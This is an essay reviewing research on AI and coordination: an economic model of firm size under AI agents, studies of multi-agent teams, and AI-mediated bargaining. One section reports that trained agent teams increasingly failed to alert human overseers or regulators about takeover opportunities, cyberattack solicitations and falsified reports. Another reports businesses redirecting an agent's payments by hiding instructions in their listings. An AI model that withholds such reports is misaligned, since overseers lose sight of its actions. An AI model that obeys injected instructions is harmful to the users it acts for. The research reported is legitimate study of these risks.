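A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores for coding and writing, so it stays low if either score is low. A firm made up only of coders has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 for each task, so its competence is 5, even though no individual has become more skilled. Output per person rises from 5.0 to 13.8.

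Adding one coordinator to each team of six raises the team's average coordination enough to make seven the best size, and total output rises from 165 to 182. Each specialist earns 4.15. Each coordinator earns 2.41, though coordinators look like the worst workers in the economy and would earn only 0.70 alone. A test of individual skills would have missed nearly all of their value. Even with coordinators, one firm of fourteen would produce only 176, so the limit on size is higher but still exists.

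Imas and colleagues then let firms rent any number of copies of an AI agent at a price of 1 each, measured in the same units as wages. People who choose not to work get 0.25. Firms sell in two markets. One is so large that fourteen people could not produce enough to lower its price of 0.30, and the other is a niche where buyers want at most 200 units. The outcome depends on which of the AI's capabilities has improved.

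| Regime | AI task scores | AI coordination | Best size of an all-AI firm | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | People in work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | All 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 7 | 2.90 | 1.30 | All 14 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 7 | 0.39 | 0.48 | All 14 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | No limit | 0.41 | 0.25 | 12 specialists, about 1 coordinator |
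| Superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | No limit | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 specialists |

Minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence) matches the average person working alone. But a team of copies produces less than a good human team, because the copies all have the same strengths and weaknesses, while human coders and writers make up for one another's weaknesses. A firm of seven copies produces about 5 units per copy, compared with 13 per person in a team of seven people. Everyone keeps their job, but cheap copies add so much output that the price of output falls by a third, and wages fall with it.

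Supercompetent AI is better than every person at both tasks. Each copy produces about 35 units, but the best size for a firm is still seven copies, because the copies work together no better than before. Coordinators become worth more than specialists for the first time, because one coordinator can raise the output of several very productive copies. The specialists move to the niche market.

Copies of supercooperative AI are no better at coding or writing than copies of minimal AGI, but any number of them can usefully work together. One giant AI firm takes over the large market. Specialists earn almost the same wage as under supercompetent AI, whose task scores are seven times higher. Coordinators do worse, because they were only good at coordinating and the AI no longer needs help with that.

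Superintelligence combines both advances and puts both coordinators out of work. The specialists keep their jobs in the niche market, where they earn 0.27, barely more than they would get by staying at home. Imas and colleagues describe only the point at which AI first crosses both thresholds, so we can infer little from the surviving jobs about what happens if AI keeps improving.

Specialists' wages fall, but so does the price of what these firms make, from 0.30 to 0.20 under minimal AGI and to less than 0.03 under supercompetent AI. A specialist's wage therefore buys about 14 units of it in each of the first three rows. The wage buys less only when spent on other things, including computing power, whose prices do not fall in the model.

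### Slow and sudden job losses

People keep their jobs so easily in this example partly because they will work for as little as 0.25. Imas and colleagues also tried a version in which nobody will work for less than 1, the price of an AI copy.

In one scenario, AI coordination stays at 0.96 while AI task scores rise gradually from 3. A firm that employs both people and AI gradually replaces its specialists, going from between four and five to none when the scores reach about 3.3. In another scenario, the task scores stay at 4 while coordination rises from 0.80. The specialists start in firms that also use AI and move to human-only firms as coordination nears 0.85, and all twelve keep their jobs up to that point. All-AI firms then become cheaper, the human-only firms close, and specialist employment drops to zero.

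The AI firms that do this have only about eleven copies each. So in the model, a small improvement in coordination can cause mass unemployment long before AI becomes supercooperative, because it changes which option costs less.

In a firm with both people and AI agents, growth can also lead to further growth. Coordination matters more in a large firm than in a small one, so if agents coordinate better than people, a growing firm has a reason to replace people with agents. That raises the firm's average coordination, which raises its best size, and the firm grows again. While people remain the better coordinators, a firm that replaces them with cheaper agents lowers its average coordination, which holds back its growth.

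Firms might not keep growing after AI crosses the threshold, either, because buyers want only so much of any product. Once better coordination raises output per agent faster than sales can grow, a firm needs fewer agents to supply the whole market, so its workforce shrinks even as its output rises.

### The closest match to a coordination explosion

Supercooperative AI is the part of the model closest to what tailcalled described. Better cooperation between agents is enough to reorganise a large market, even if the AI doesn't outthink people and nobody uses it to design better AI. The change could also be abrupt, since a firm's best size rises from 57 to 174 between 0.97 and 0.99 and has no limit at 1.

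The model does not exactly match tailcalled's idea, because tailcalled imagined AI helping people to coordinate, while in the model it is mainly AI agents that coordinate with one another. But the formula can also be applied to the original idea. If something like the bug-recording system raised a human firm's coordination from 0.75 to 0.85, the firm's best size would go from 6 to about 11, and output per worker would rise by 24 percent. Raising coordination all the way to 1 would roughly double output per worker. This gain does not depend very much on φ. If φ were three times as large, output per worker would rise to about 2.7 times its original level.

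A doubling of output per worker would be enormous by the standards of most technologies, but it would happen only once and would fall well short of the agricultural or industrial revolution. So if the model is roughly right, helping people to coordinate better would give a society a gain something like the one from electricity. The more radical outcome requires crossing the threshold, and it is hard to see how people could do that while their own attention remains limited. Crossing it would probably take organisations made up mostly of AI agents.

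The supercooperative regime would be a strange kind of coordination explosion. A single firm becomes extremely good at joint work, and people who were talented at coordination lose their wage premium. The model includes only cooperation inside firms, so society as a whole might be no better at settling disputes or agreeing on rules.

### How much weight the model can bear

Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is "a little 'ad hoc'". They chose it to make the numbers concrete, and the figure of 57 workers at a coordination of 0.97 is not based on data. For their general results, they assume much less about production, but they still assume that the output of very large firms follows a power law, meaning that it is proportional to the firm's size raised to some exponent. AI is supercooperative when the exponent for an all-AI firm is above 1.

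This makes the central result less surprising than it sounds. An exponent above 1 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles output, so the largest firm has the lowest costs and takes the market. Economists have long known that increasing returns favour concentration. The model adds a careful account of how people's jobs and wages would change along the way, but it gives no independent reason to believe that AI will cross the threshold.

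Crossing the threshold might not change much at first. The formula implies that at a coordination of 1.05, a firm would have to grow from a thousand copies to a billion to double its output per copy. At 1.60, the value in the supercooperative example, it would need to grow only about threefold. The sharp jump to a single giant firm appears only as the market becomes infinitely large, and Imas and colleagues say they have not established a jump in a finite market. Their suggestion that an improvement too small for any benchmark to detect could reorganise an economy is therefore much more convincing for huge markets than for ordinary ones.

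The model also includes only the cost of managing, whereas Coase weighed that against the cost of using the market. If AI agents made it almost free to find contractors and agree terms with them, firms might shrink even as they became easier to run. Imas and colleagues mention research on this possibility but concentrate on what happens inside the firm.

Another of Coase's limits is that a growing firm may have to pay more for its workers, but the model assumes it can rent any number of AI copies at the same price. A real firm that wanted a billion copies would need so much computing power that its own demand would push up the price. Imas and colleagues list capacity limits, regulation and competition between AI providers among the things that would probably prevent a single firm from taking over.

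Another difficulty is that a single number, y∗, represents everything that makes large organisations hard to run. Lost messages and clashing interests both lower y∗, although they call for different remedies. Agents that exchange information perfectly could still have a low y∗ if they pursue different goals.

The early evidence is ambiguous. Imas and colleagues cite research in which start-ups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than similar young firms and have flatter hierarchies. They take this as a sign of smaller firms, which they expect while AI is competent but coordinates badly. But the model counts AI copies towards a firm's size, so a start-up with ten employees and a thousand agents would be a large firm, even though its payroll would list only the ten employees. Imas and colleagues recommend collecting data on firms' spending on both people and AI, which would help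 to show whether firms are getting smaller.

In a note announcing the work, Imas predicted that AI would probably affect wages before employment or the structure of markets. That fits the minimal AGI regime, where wages fall and everyone keeps their job, but it fits the evidence on junior workers less well. In the studies the paper cites, junior employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 8 to 19 percent, while starting wages have fallen by about 4 percent. Employers may find it easier to stop hiring than to cut pay, whereas wages in the model adjust freely.

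Imas and colleagues present these as scenarios and repeatedly warn against reading them as a forecast. The model does not represent how AI develops over time. The researchers change AI capabilities themselves, and AI need not pass through the four regimes in order. The model also leaves out AI research by firms. A real supercooperative firm could have its copies design better AI, and their competence would then be unlikely to stay at the level of an average person.

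## How well teams of AI agents coordinate so far

In the model by Imas and colleagues, the size of a firm depends on how well agents' output holds up as their number grows. Researchers have begun to measure this in real teams of AI agents, and OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a single problem. The results can be misleading because a team may improve on a single agent either by finishing sooner, since its members work at the same time, or by getting a better result from the same amount of computing. Researchers usually measure computing in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Most of the gains so far are in speed.

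### How a team works

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It describes a language model trained to work as an organisation. One agent acts as chief executive. It reads the task, hires the specialists it needs, up to eight, and gives each a role such as data engineer or verifier. All the agents are copies of the same model, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done since they started.

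The agents coordinate with tools much like those in an office. They post in topic channels, send private messages, keep plans in a shared archive and work on the same files. Each agent chooses whether to receive a channel's posts in full, see only short previews or mute the channel. This choice matters because a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and every message uses up some of that limit. Messages reach an agent only after it has finished its current step.

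Any agent can also read the complete record of what a colleague has read and written. If Ana and Ben were agents, Ben could look up every failed attempt that came before Ana's bug fix. Imas and colleagues expected such access to give AI an advantage over people, but reading the record still takes time.

### Why communication becomes expensive

A team of n has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of members. If every pair talks, a team of 5 has 10 conversations to keep up and a team of 50 has 1,225, more than 120 times as many.

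Zarov and colleagues turn this into a simple model. Suppose each channel between two agents takes up a fraction c of each agent's time. In a fully connected team, every agent has n − 1 channels, so the share of time it spends communicating is:

u = c(n − 1)

In a reporting tree, every agent except the one at the top reports to exactly one other, so there are only n − 1 channels in total. Each channel occupies two agents, which makes the average share:

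u = 2c(n − 1)/n

In the table, each channel takes 1 percent of an agent's time. The last two columns give the working time left over, measured in full-time agents.

| Agents | Pairs | Time communicating, fully connected | Time communicating, tree | Work left, fully connected | Work left, tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 4% | 1.6% | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 190 | 19% | 1.9% | 16.2 | 19.6 |
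| 50 | 1,225 | 49% | 2% | 25.5 | 49 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99% | 2% | 1 | 98 |

Once the fully connected team has about 50 agents, each agent added takes up more of the others' time than it contributes, and a team of 100 gets as much done as a single agent.

Agents in the tree spend little time communicating on average, but the lead carries a much heavier load. If 49 agents all report directly to one lead, the lead spends 49 percent of its time communicating and the others spend 1 percent each. A layer of middle managers would reduce the lead's load, but messages would take longer to arrive and might lose detail.

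In practice, communication takes far more than 1 percent per channel. On long programming and betting tasks, the Avalon teams spent 12 percent of their working time on coordination with a budget of one specialist, 27 percent with four and 30 percent with eight. The tree model fits this flattening curve well if each channel takes about 16 percent of an agent's time, but the fully connected model fits badly. This comparison depends partly on counting all use of the shared archive as coordination.

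Some of the time agents spend coordinating is useful, since it lets them divide up the work and catch one another's errors. Teams that barely coordinated scored below average, and so did teams that spent more than 40 percent of their time on it. Harder problems may require more discussion, so this doesn't prove that too much talk lowered the scores.

Even free communication would not help with work that has to happen in sequence. Zarov and colleagues write the time a team needs, as a fraction of the time one agent needs, as:

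τ = (1 − p) + p/(nφρ) + d

Here p is the share of the task that agents can divide, φ is the share of their time they spend on the task itself, ρ is the share of their parallel work that is useful, and d is the delay that coordination adds. Suppose eight agents can divide 80 percent of a task. With perfect coordination, they would finish in 30 percent of the time one agent would need. If they spend 30 percent of their time communicating, waste 30 percent of the rest on duplicated work, and add a delay equal to 10 percent of the single agent's time, they need about half as long as one agent.

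### One reward for the whole team

Developers have mostly assembled agent teams from models trained to work alone. Zarov and colleagues instead trained whole teams with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the more successful attempts. Each team received a single score, and training gave equal credit to everything its agents wrote, including the work of agents that got in the way.

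This training could easily have failed, because the score doesn't show which agents deserved it. Partly for that reason, the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 trained only the lead agent. But the Avalon model's average score on 16 benchmarks it wasn't trained on rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent over 200 training steps. That average covers both its work alone and its work in teams.

The researchers also had to reward speed, since a slow agent might eventually earn the same score as a fast team. They stopped each attempt at a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, and counted what the team had achieved by then. They penalised teams for hiring fewer specialists than allowed, so the model's readiness to hire is weak evidence that hiring helped.

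After training, the model did better with eight hires than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points. Two models without this training, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, did worse as teams than alone on 12 of the 16. This suggests that models can learn to coordinate, although the other two may have done worse only because they were unfamiliar with the tools.

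### Similar scores in a third of the time

On a benchmark of very hard mathematical proofs, the model scored 23.8 percent alone and 39.0 percent with eight hires. But teams of this size wrote four to eight times as many tokens as a single agent on nearly every benchmark, and a single agent might also have done better with more time to think. To test this, Zarov and colleagues made one agent keep working until it had written as much as the eight-hire team. They also had eight agents attempt each task separately, and then had another copy of the model choose the best answer.

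| Benchmark | One agent | Two hires | Four hires | Eight hires | One agent, same tokens as eight hires | Eight separate attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical proofs | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Difficult web searches (BrowseComp) | 19.3% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
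| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

With the same number of tokens, the single agent scored 38.8 percent on the proofs, so extra computing could explain nearly all of the eight-hire team's gain. Across the 14 benchmarks with both comparisons, the team averaged less than half a point more than the single agent with equal tokens, and less than a point more than the separate attempts. The team had a clearer lead on JobBench, whose tasks agents can divide among themselves. Separate attempts did best on web searches, where one lucky attempt is enough if the selector recognises the answer.

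The smaller teams did better on the proofs than either the eight-hire team or the single agent with equal tokens, and they probably used fewer tokens. This is the best sign in the study that teamwork can get more out of the same amount of computing, but each team attempted only 30 problems, four times each.

On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, a team with eight hires solved 12 of 51 tasks, while a single agent solved 14 and a team with two hires solved 18. Anthropic's engineers had already reported in 2025 that most coding suited agent teams poorly because the agents' tasks depended too much on one another.

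The gain in speed was much larger. Across 12 benchmarks, the single agent with equal tokens took about three times as long as the team, and the separate attempts took nearly twice as long. One proof took the team 48 minutes and the single agent 132. But a single agent that could stop at any point was often faster than the team, which took between 0.7 and 2.6 times as long as that agent on nearly all the benchmarks.

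These times are calculated rather than measured. They assume that every agent writes 50 tokens a second and never waits for a chip. A company with too few chips would have to make its agents take turns and would lose much of the advantage.

Teams are also slow to start. On medical questions that took less than three minutes, the team was three times slower than one agent. On research questions, it did worse than one agent when both had three minutes, and better when both had five or more. On engineering and research problems lasting up to 12 hours, teams with two or four hires overtook the single agent after about 25 minutes, but finished only about one point ahead. The eight-hire team finished slightly behind the single agent.

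### The hierarchies that emerged

Early in training, all the specialists usually reported directly to the chief executive. Later, the chief executive hired more lead engineers, whose share of hires on software-building tasks rose from about 1 percent to 11 percent. The other specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as one another's.

In Garicano's theory, agents higher in a hierarchy answer the questions that others can't. But the Avalon leads did more of the building than anyone else and spent only 6.5 percent of their actions on coordination, compared with 31 percent for the other specialists. Zarov and colleagues compare this to a surgical team, in which one person operates and the rest assist. The share of plans that split a program into parts for different agents fell from 71 to 36 percent, while the share in which one agent built the program and others tested and reviewed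 it rose from 22 to 49 percent.

Reviewing seems to have helped. In one team, a critic found a counterexample to a step in a colleague's proof, and the team submitted another agent's proof, which earned full marks. Having one main builder also greatly reduces communication, because fewer agents need to understand the whole design. But the team then does less work in parallel, so it loses some of the speed that is its main advantage.

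Mollick had predicted that people would need to design agent teams as carefully as companies, but withdrew the prediction in October. Mollick (2026) concludes in *The Dot and the Swarm* that AI can learn to organise work. The Avalon results partly support this, since nobody told the model to hire leads. But the researchers did give it a chief executive, and the model had learned from human writing, which includes a lot about how companies work.

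### Fewer reports to people

Zarov and colleagues also tested how the agents behaved when something was wrong, running each scenario 30 times at each of ten stages of training.

In a takeover scenario, 2,400 agents had the chance to remove a human committee's control over them, and none did. But the share of teams that reported a concern to an independent inspector fell from 100 percent at the earliest stage to at most 7 percent from step 100 onwards. In another scenario, modelled on a July 2026 incident in which agents coordinated without permission, other agents urged them to join a cyberattack. None joined, but the share of runs in which an agent alerted the people in charge fell from 77 percent to zero.

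The decline partly reversed in a whistleblowing scenario, where the agents had to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report. At least 99 percent refused at every stage. The share that also told the regulator fell from 68 percent to below 40 percent, recovered fully, then fell again to 53 percent by the end.

The agents mostly still recognised that something was wrong and considered telling someone. Zarov and colleagues suggest that they stopped telling anyone because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, but the experiments can't confirm this. The researchers also didn't train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so the shared reward may not be the cause.

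The Avalon agents became more helpful to one another but mostly less forthcoming with people outside the team. A company full of such teams could work faster while its managers knew less about what they were doing. This matters for the coordination explosion hypothesis, which requires information to reach whoever needs it across a whole society.

Learning to work as a team did not make the agents better at cooperating in general. In a game called a stag hunt, everyone does best if enough players take a risk together, but each can choose a smaller, guaranteed payoff instead. The share of agents who took the risk fell from 98 to 56 percent during training. They expressed more worry about what the others would do, but did not talk more about their own interests. In another game, where players could contribute to a common pool, contributions stayed at 94 to 97 percent when players could punish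 one another and varied between 31 and 81 percent when they couldn't.

### Where larger teams lose effort

Teams of agents sometimes fail for practical reasons. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examined more than 1,600 records of agents at work and found 14 types of failure, grouped into badly designed systems, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking. When the researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, many of them got stuck on the same bug at once.

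Better tools can remove some of these obstacles. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, found that hundreds of agents working on the same code overwhelmed Git, the standard system for recording changes. One of its earlier teams of agents peaked at about 1,000 changes an hour. Cursor's replacement for Git handles peaks of about 1,000 a second, or 3,600 times as many, though the amount of useful work may not have grown as much.

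A deeper problem is that copies of one model tend to think alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure how many independent agents a team is really worth. The title refers to an old finding that people pull less hard on a rope as more people join in. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' answers, a team of N agents is worth:

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

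With a correlation of 0.5, thirty agents are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of extra agents can bring the total above two.

Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to 30 copies of small models debate exam questions and mathematical problems. By their measure, the debating teams produced only about 1.2 to 1.8 agents' worth of distinct answers. Only teams that mixed different models exceeded that range. On the hardest set of word problems, agents that reconsidered their own answers without seeing anyone else's produced about six agents' worth. Debate made agents more accurate, but reconsidering their own answers helped almost as much.

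Agents that all find the right answer also score low on this measure, so a low score is not always bad. The agents in this study all answered the same short question, whereas agents on a real project can divide the work. The result therefore explains why thirty opinions from one model are little more useful than one, but it is weaker evidence about thirty agents building a program.

The value of teamwork may also fall as models improve. Kim and colleagues compared five kinds of team in 260 configurations with equal tools and computing. Zarov and colleagues report that the benefit of coordination in this study shrank as the single agent became stronger. If this continues, stronger models will have less need of a team to get a good answer, although a team may still be faster.

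### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. In *Noam Brown* (2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher who works on agent teams, Patel puts the effort at 10,000 agents, 130 billion tokens and 88 hours. Patel estimates that one person would need 4,000 years of full-time work to do as much thinking. At the 50 tokens a second that Zarov and colleagues assume, a single agent would need about 80 years.

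According to *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, a Chinese account of the interview by 许, Brown nevertheless said that teamwork contributed at most 10 percent and that the main cause was a very capable general model. The estimate covers only this proof, and it is rough because OpenAI never tried the problem with a single agent. But Brown works on agent teams, and so would be more likely to overstate their importance than to understate it.

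The estimate is hard to reconcile with a saving of 80 years unless Brown meant ability rather than speed. On that reading, the model was good enough to find the proof, and the number of agents determined how long it took.

OpenAI's researchers also did some of the coordinating. They chose which version of the problem each group would work on, moved agents from one problem to another, and used the company's coding agent, Codex, to pass ideas between groups. The run therefore provides little evidence about whether 10,000 agents could organise themselves.

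### Returns are still diminishing

In *Swarm Scaling* (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 475*), Ord calculates that a team of four agents working in parallel needs about twice as many tokens as one agent to do equally well. Each agent then writes about half as much as the single agent would, so the team could finish in about half the time.

More generally, n agents achieve as much as one agent that writes nᵠ times as many tokens as each of them does. Economists call the exponent λ instead of φ.

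For n agents, the multiplier is n^λ. With ten agents it is between three and five, so λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7.

The Avalon results suggest a similar figure for speed. A chief executive and eight hires took about a third of the time to match the single agent given equal tokens, which is the speedup a λ of 0.5 implies for nine agents. The two studies disagree about how many tokens a team needs. Ord's team needed twice as many as a single agent, while the Avalon team needed no more. But Zarov and colleagues made their single agent keep writing after it would have stopped, which probably wasted some of its tokens.

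Ord's range implies that 10,000 agents would be worth between 81 and 625 times as much as one agent working for the same length of time. Nobody has checked whether the pattern holds for that many agents, and Brown concedes in the interview with Patel that "we don't have very good science" on teams of this size.

Scores also level off in smaller teams. Averaged over 16 benchmarks, the Avalon model scored 48.7 percent alone, 52.8 percent with two hires, 53.2 percent with four and 52.3 percent with eight. According to Zarov and colleagues, Anthropic found that scores kept rising in teams of up to 100 agents working for 24 hours, but by less and less.

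The amount of code the Avalon teams wrote grew roughly as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed goal, where there may have been no more code to write. These figures understate the returns somewhat because they leave out the chief executive's contribution. Even so, none of the measurements suggests that output per agent rises with team size, as it would if the exponent were above the threshold of y∗ = 1.

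Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents will make AI dramatically more capable, and the evidence so far supports this view. Large teams can still be worth the money when speed matters. If λ is 0.5, halving the time a task takes requires four times as many agents and doubles the bill. OpenAI could reasonably pay many times more to get a proof in four days instead of 80 years, but one agent is enough for a two-line bug fix like Ana's.

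## Bargaining and collective decisions between parties with different interests

Ana and Ben both want a program that doesn't crash. But suppose Carla runs a bar and wants live music in the courtyard until one in the morning on Fridays, while Dev, who lives next door, wants to sleep. Telling Carla that the music keeps Dev awake may not help, because she may already know. One of them has to give something up, and AI can help only if it makes it easier to find terms that leave both better off.

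### Coase on noisy neighbours

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) discusses a Victorian lawsuit between a doctor and the confectioner next door, whose machinery was so noisy that the doctor couldn't use a new consulting room. The court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase pointed out that if the machinery was worth more to the confectioner than the consulting room was to the doctor, the confectioner could still have paid the doctor to put up with the noise.

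Suppose a late Friday is worth $60 to Carla, and Dev would need $40 to feel no worse off. If the law gives Dev a right to quiet, Carla can buy his permission for anything between $40 and $60. If the law lets bars play until one, Dev would offer at most $40 to stop the music, and Carla would refuse. The music plays under either law, and the law only affects whether Carla pays Dev. If the noise cost Dev $80, he would get a quiet night under either law. Coase argued that if bargaining were free, neighbours would settle on whichever outcome was worth more in total.

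Coase knew that bargaining has transaction costs. People have to find out who is affected, agree on terms and make sure everyone sticks to them. These costs often exceed what a deal would be worth.

Who starts with the right can also matter more than the simple version suggests. Krier notes in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that people tend to demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. Dev might demand at least $70 to give up a right to quiet but pay only $40 to acquire it. Whether the music plays would then depend on whether the law gave him that right in the first place.

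### From search to enforcement

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents might very cheaply learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep to them. Obadia (2026), writing for the British research funder ARIA, argues that AI is already collapsing the cost of these tasks. Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, imagines everyone having a personal agent that bargains for them all day. In Carla and Dev's case, it might work as follows.

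Carla's agent first has to find everyone who can hear the courtyard, and Dev's agent has to know what he wants. It may have learned from earlier conversations that he doesn't mind noise on Saturdays, but that on some Fridays he has work early the next morning. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to do best where preferences are simple, as when someone sells a house and cares only about price and speed. Buying a house involves dozens of considerations, and small mistakes about each add up. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI copies of people search for partners on their behalf. In the model, when enough traits matter, people do better meeting two others in person than having slightly inaccurate copies search an unlimited population. A dispute over noise involves fewer preferences, so it is closer to selling a house than to finding a partner.

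Carla's agent then makes an offer. Because an agent's time costs so little, it can negotiate with every neighbour at once and start months ahead. The payment doesn't have to be in dollars. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in exchange for a virtual currency, which it spends on something its own user cares about more. Dev could likewise save up credit from his Fridays and spend it when he wants to hold a party.

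The agreement can be far more detailed than anything two neighbours would bother to write down. Carla might pay Dev $50 for permission to play music until 1 a.m. below a set volume, and agree to stop earlier if Dev has to work the next morning. Krier suggests that a negotiation now costing $10,000 in legal fees might one day cost pennies.

To enforce the deal, a third party could hold Carla's $50 in escrow until she has kept her side. A sound meter on Dev's wall would trigger the payment. But Dev could hold a radio next to the meter, and Carla could muffle it, so somebody still has to settle disputes about the evidence. Krier accepts that courts must back all such agreements, because an agent can't force anyone to pay.

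### Two experiments with trading agents

Researchers have tested the earlier steps more than enforcement. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents represented customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating, and got no value from an order unless it included all of them. The customer's agent had to search, ask businesses what they offered, compare proposals and pay.

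When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches to choose from, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse. As the search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, which may have worsened its result. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

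The agents also accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, which made a fast reply worth 10 to 30 times as much as a good offer. Such an agent could find Dev a deal at $41 and never discover that Carla would have paid $60. Some models were also easy to cheat. A business could redirect nearly all of GPT-4o's payments to itself by hiding instructions in its own description, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick. These models are all at least a year old, so newer ones may not have these weaknesses, but the experiment shows that easier search doesn't guarantee a good choice.

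In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they would like to buy and sell and at what prices. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend in an online market, where it haggled in ordinary language without consulting that person. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the actual goods. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. On average, the employees rated the deals as fair, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

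Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of the four versions, it randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

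People with the weaker agent barely noticed the disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as people with the stronger agent did, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. If Carla can afford a better agent than Dev, she will probably get the music for less, and he may never notice.

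The employees were colleagues trading things they could easily do without, so the experiment provides little evidence about bargaining between people in a serious dispute. The number of deals also doesn't show how many worthwhile deals the agents missed.

### What free bargaining cannot fix

The example has so far treated the $60 and the $40 as known, but only Carla knows what a late Friday is worth to her, and only Dev knows what it costs him. She gains by pretending to care less about the music, and he by pretending to suffer more.

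Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can get round this entirely. As *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) sets out the theorem, it applies to one buyer and one seller whose private values are independent and could fall in overlapping ranges. No procedure can then have all four of these properties:

- Every deal worth making goes through.
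- Each party does best by being honest, provided the other is honest.
- Each party is willing to take part after learning their own value.
- Nobody outside has to put in money.

One procedure does make both of them honest. Carla pays whatever Dev says the noise costs him, and Dev receives whatever Carla says the music is worth to her. Neither can improve their own price by lying. But Carla pays $40 and Dev receives $60, so somebody else has to supply the other $20.

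Without that subsidy, some good deals fail. Suppose Carla's value *v* and Dev's cost *c* could each be anything from $0 to $100 with equal probability, and write them as fractions of $100. Each submits a sealed figure. If Carla's bid is at least as high as Dev's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. Neither can then do better on average than by following these rules, given that the other does so too:

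bid = 2v/3 + 1/12

asking price = 2c/3 + 1/4

Carla, with a value of $60, bids $48.33. Dev, with a cost of $40, asks for $51.67. They don't trade, although a deal would have been worth $20 to them. Setting the bid at least equal to the asking price gives the condition for a deal:

v − c ≥ 1/4

So they trade only when the music is worth at least $25 more to Carla than it costs Dev. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, without outside money, no other procedure does better on average in this case.

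To find the loss, let *g* be the gap between value and cost. Positive gaps have a density of 1 − g, since small gaps are more common than large ones. The average gain from making every worthwhile deal would be:

∫₀¹ g(1 − g) dg = 1/6

The average gain from making only the deals with a gap of at least 1/4 is:

∫ from 1/4 to 1 of g(1 − g) dg = 9/64

That is about $14.06 out of a possible $16.67, or 84 percent. About 44 percent of the worthwhile deals fail, but the failed deals are the least valuable ones.

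Easier communication doesn't reduce this loss. The theorem covers every procedure, including one in which two agents exchange a million messages, because agents have the same incentive to mislead in each message as in a single bid. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that even its strongest agents left some gains unrealised, and cites the theorem as context.

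Giving agents more information can even reduce the gains from trade. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) compared agents with coarse and full information in auctions with many buyers and sellers. With full information, sellers asked for higher markups over their costs, whichever model they ran on. GPT-5.1 agents still matched buyers and sellers almost perfectly, but their pricing prevented some deals, and the gains they achieved fell from 98.9 to 91.0 percent of the maximum. In markets where every worthwhile trade offered a large gain, nine models completed fewer trades. Several models completed more trades where margins were narrow, so the effect of disclosure depends on the market.

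### Delegates that forget

People also withhold information because they fear how others will use it later. Dev may need sleep because of an illness that he doesn't want his neighbour to know about. If he could be sure that an AI delegate would reveal only the agreed price, he could tell it about the illness and let it take that into account.

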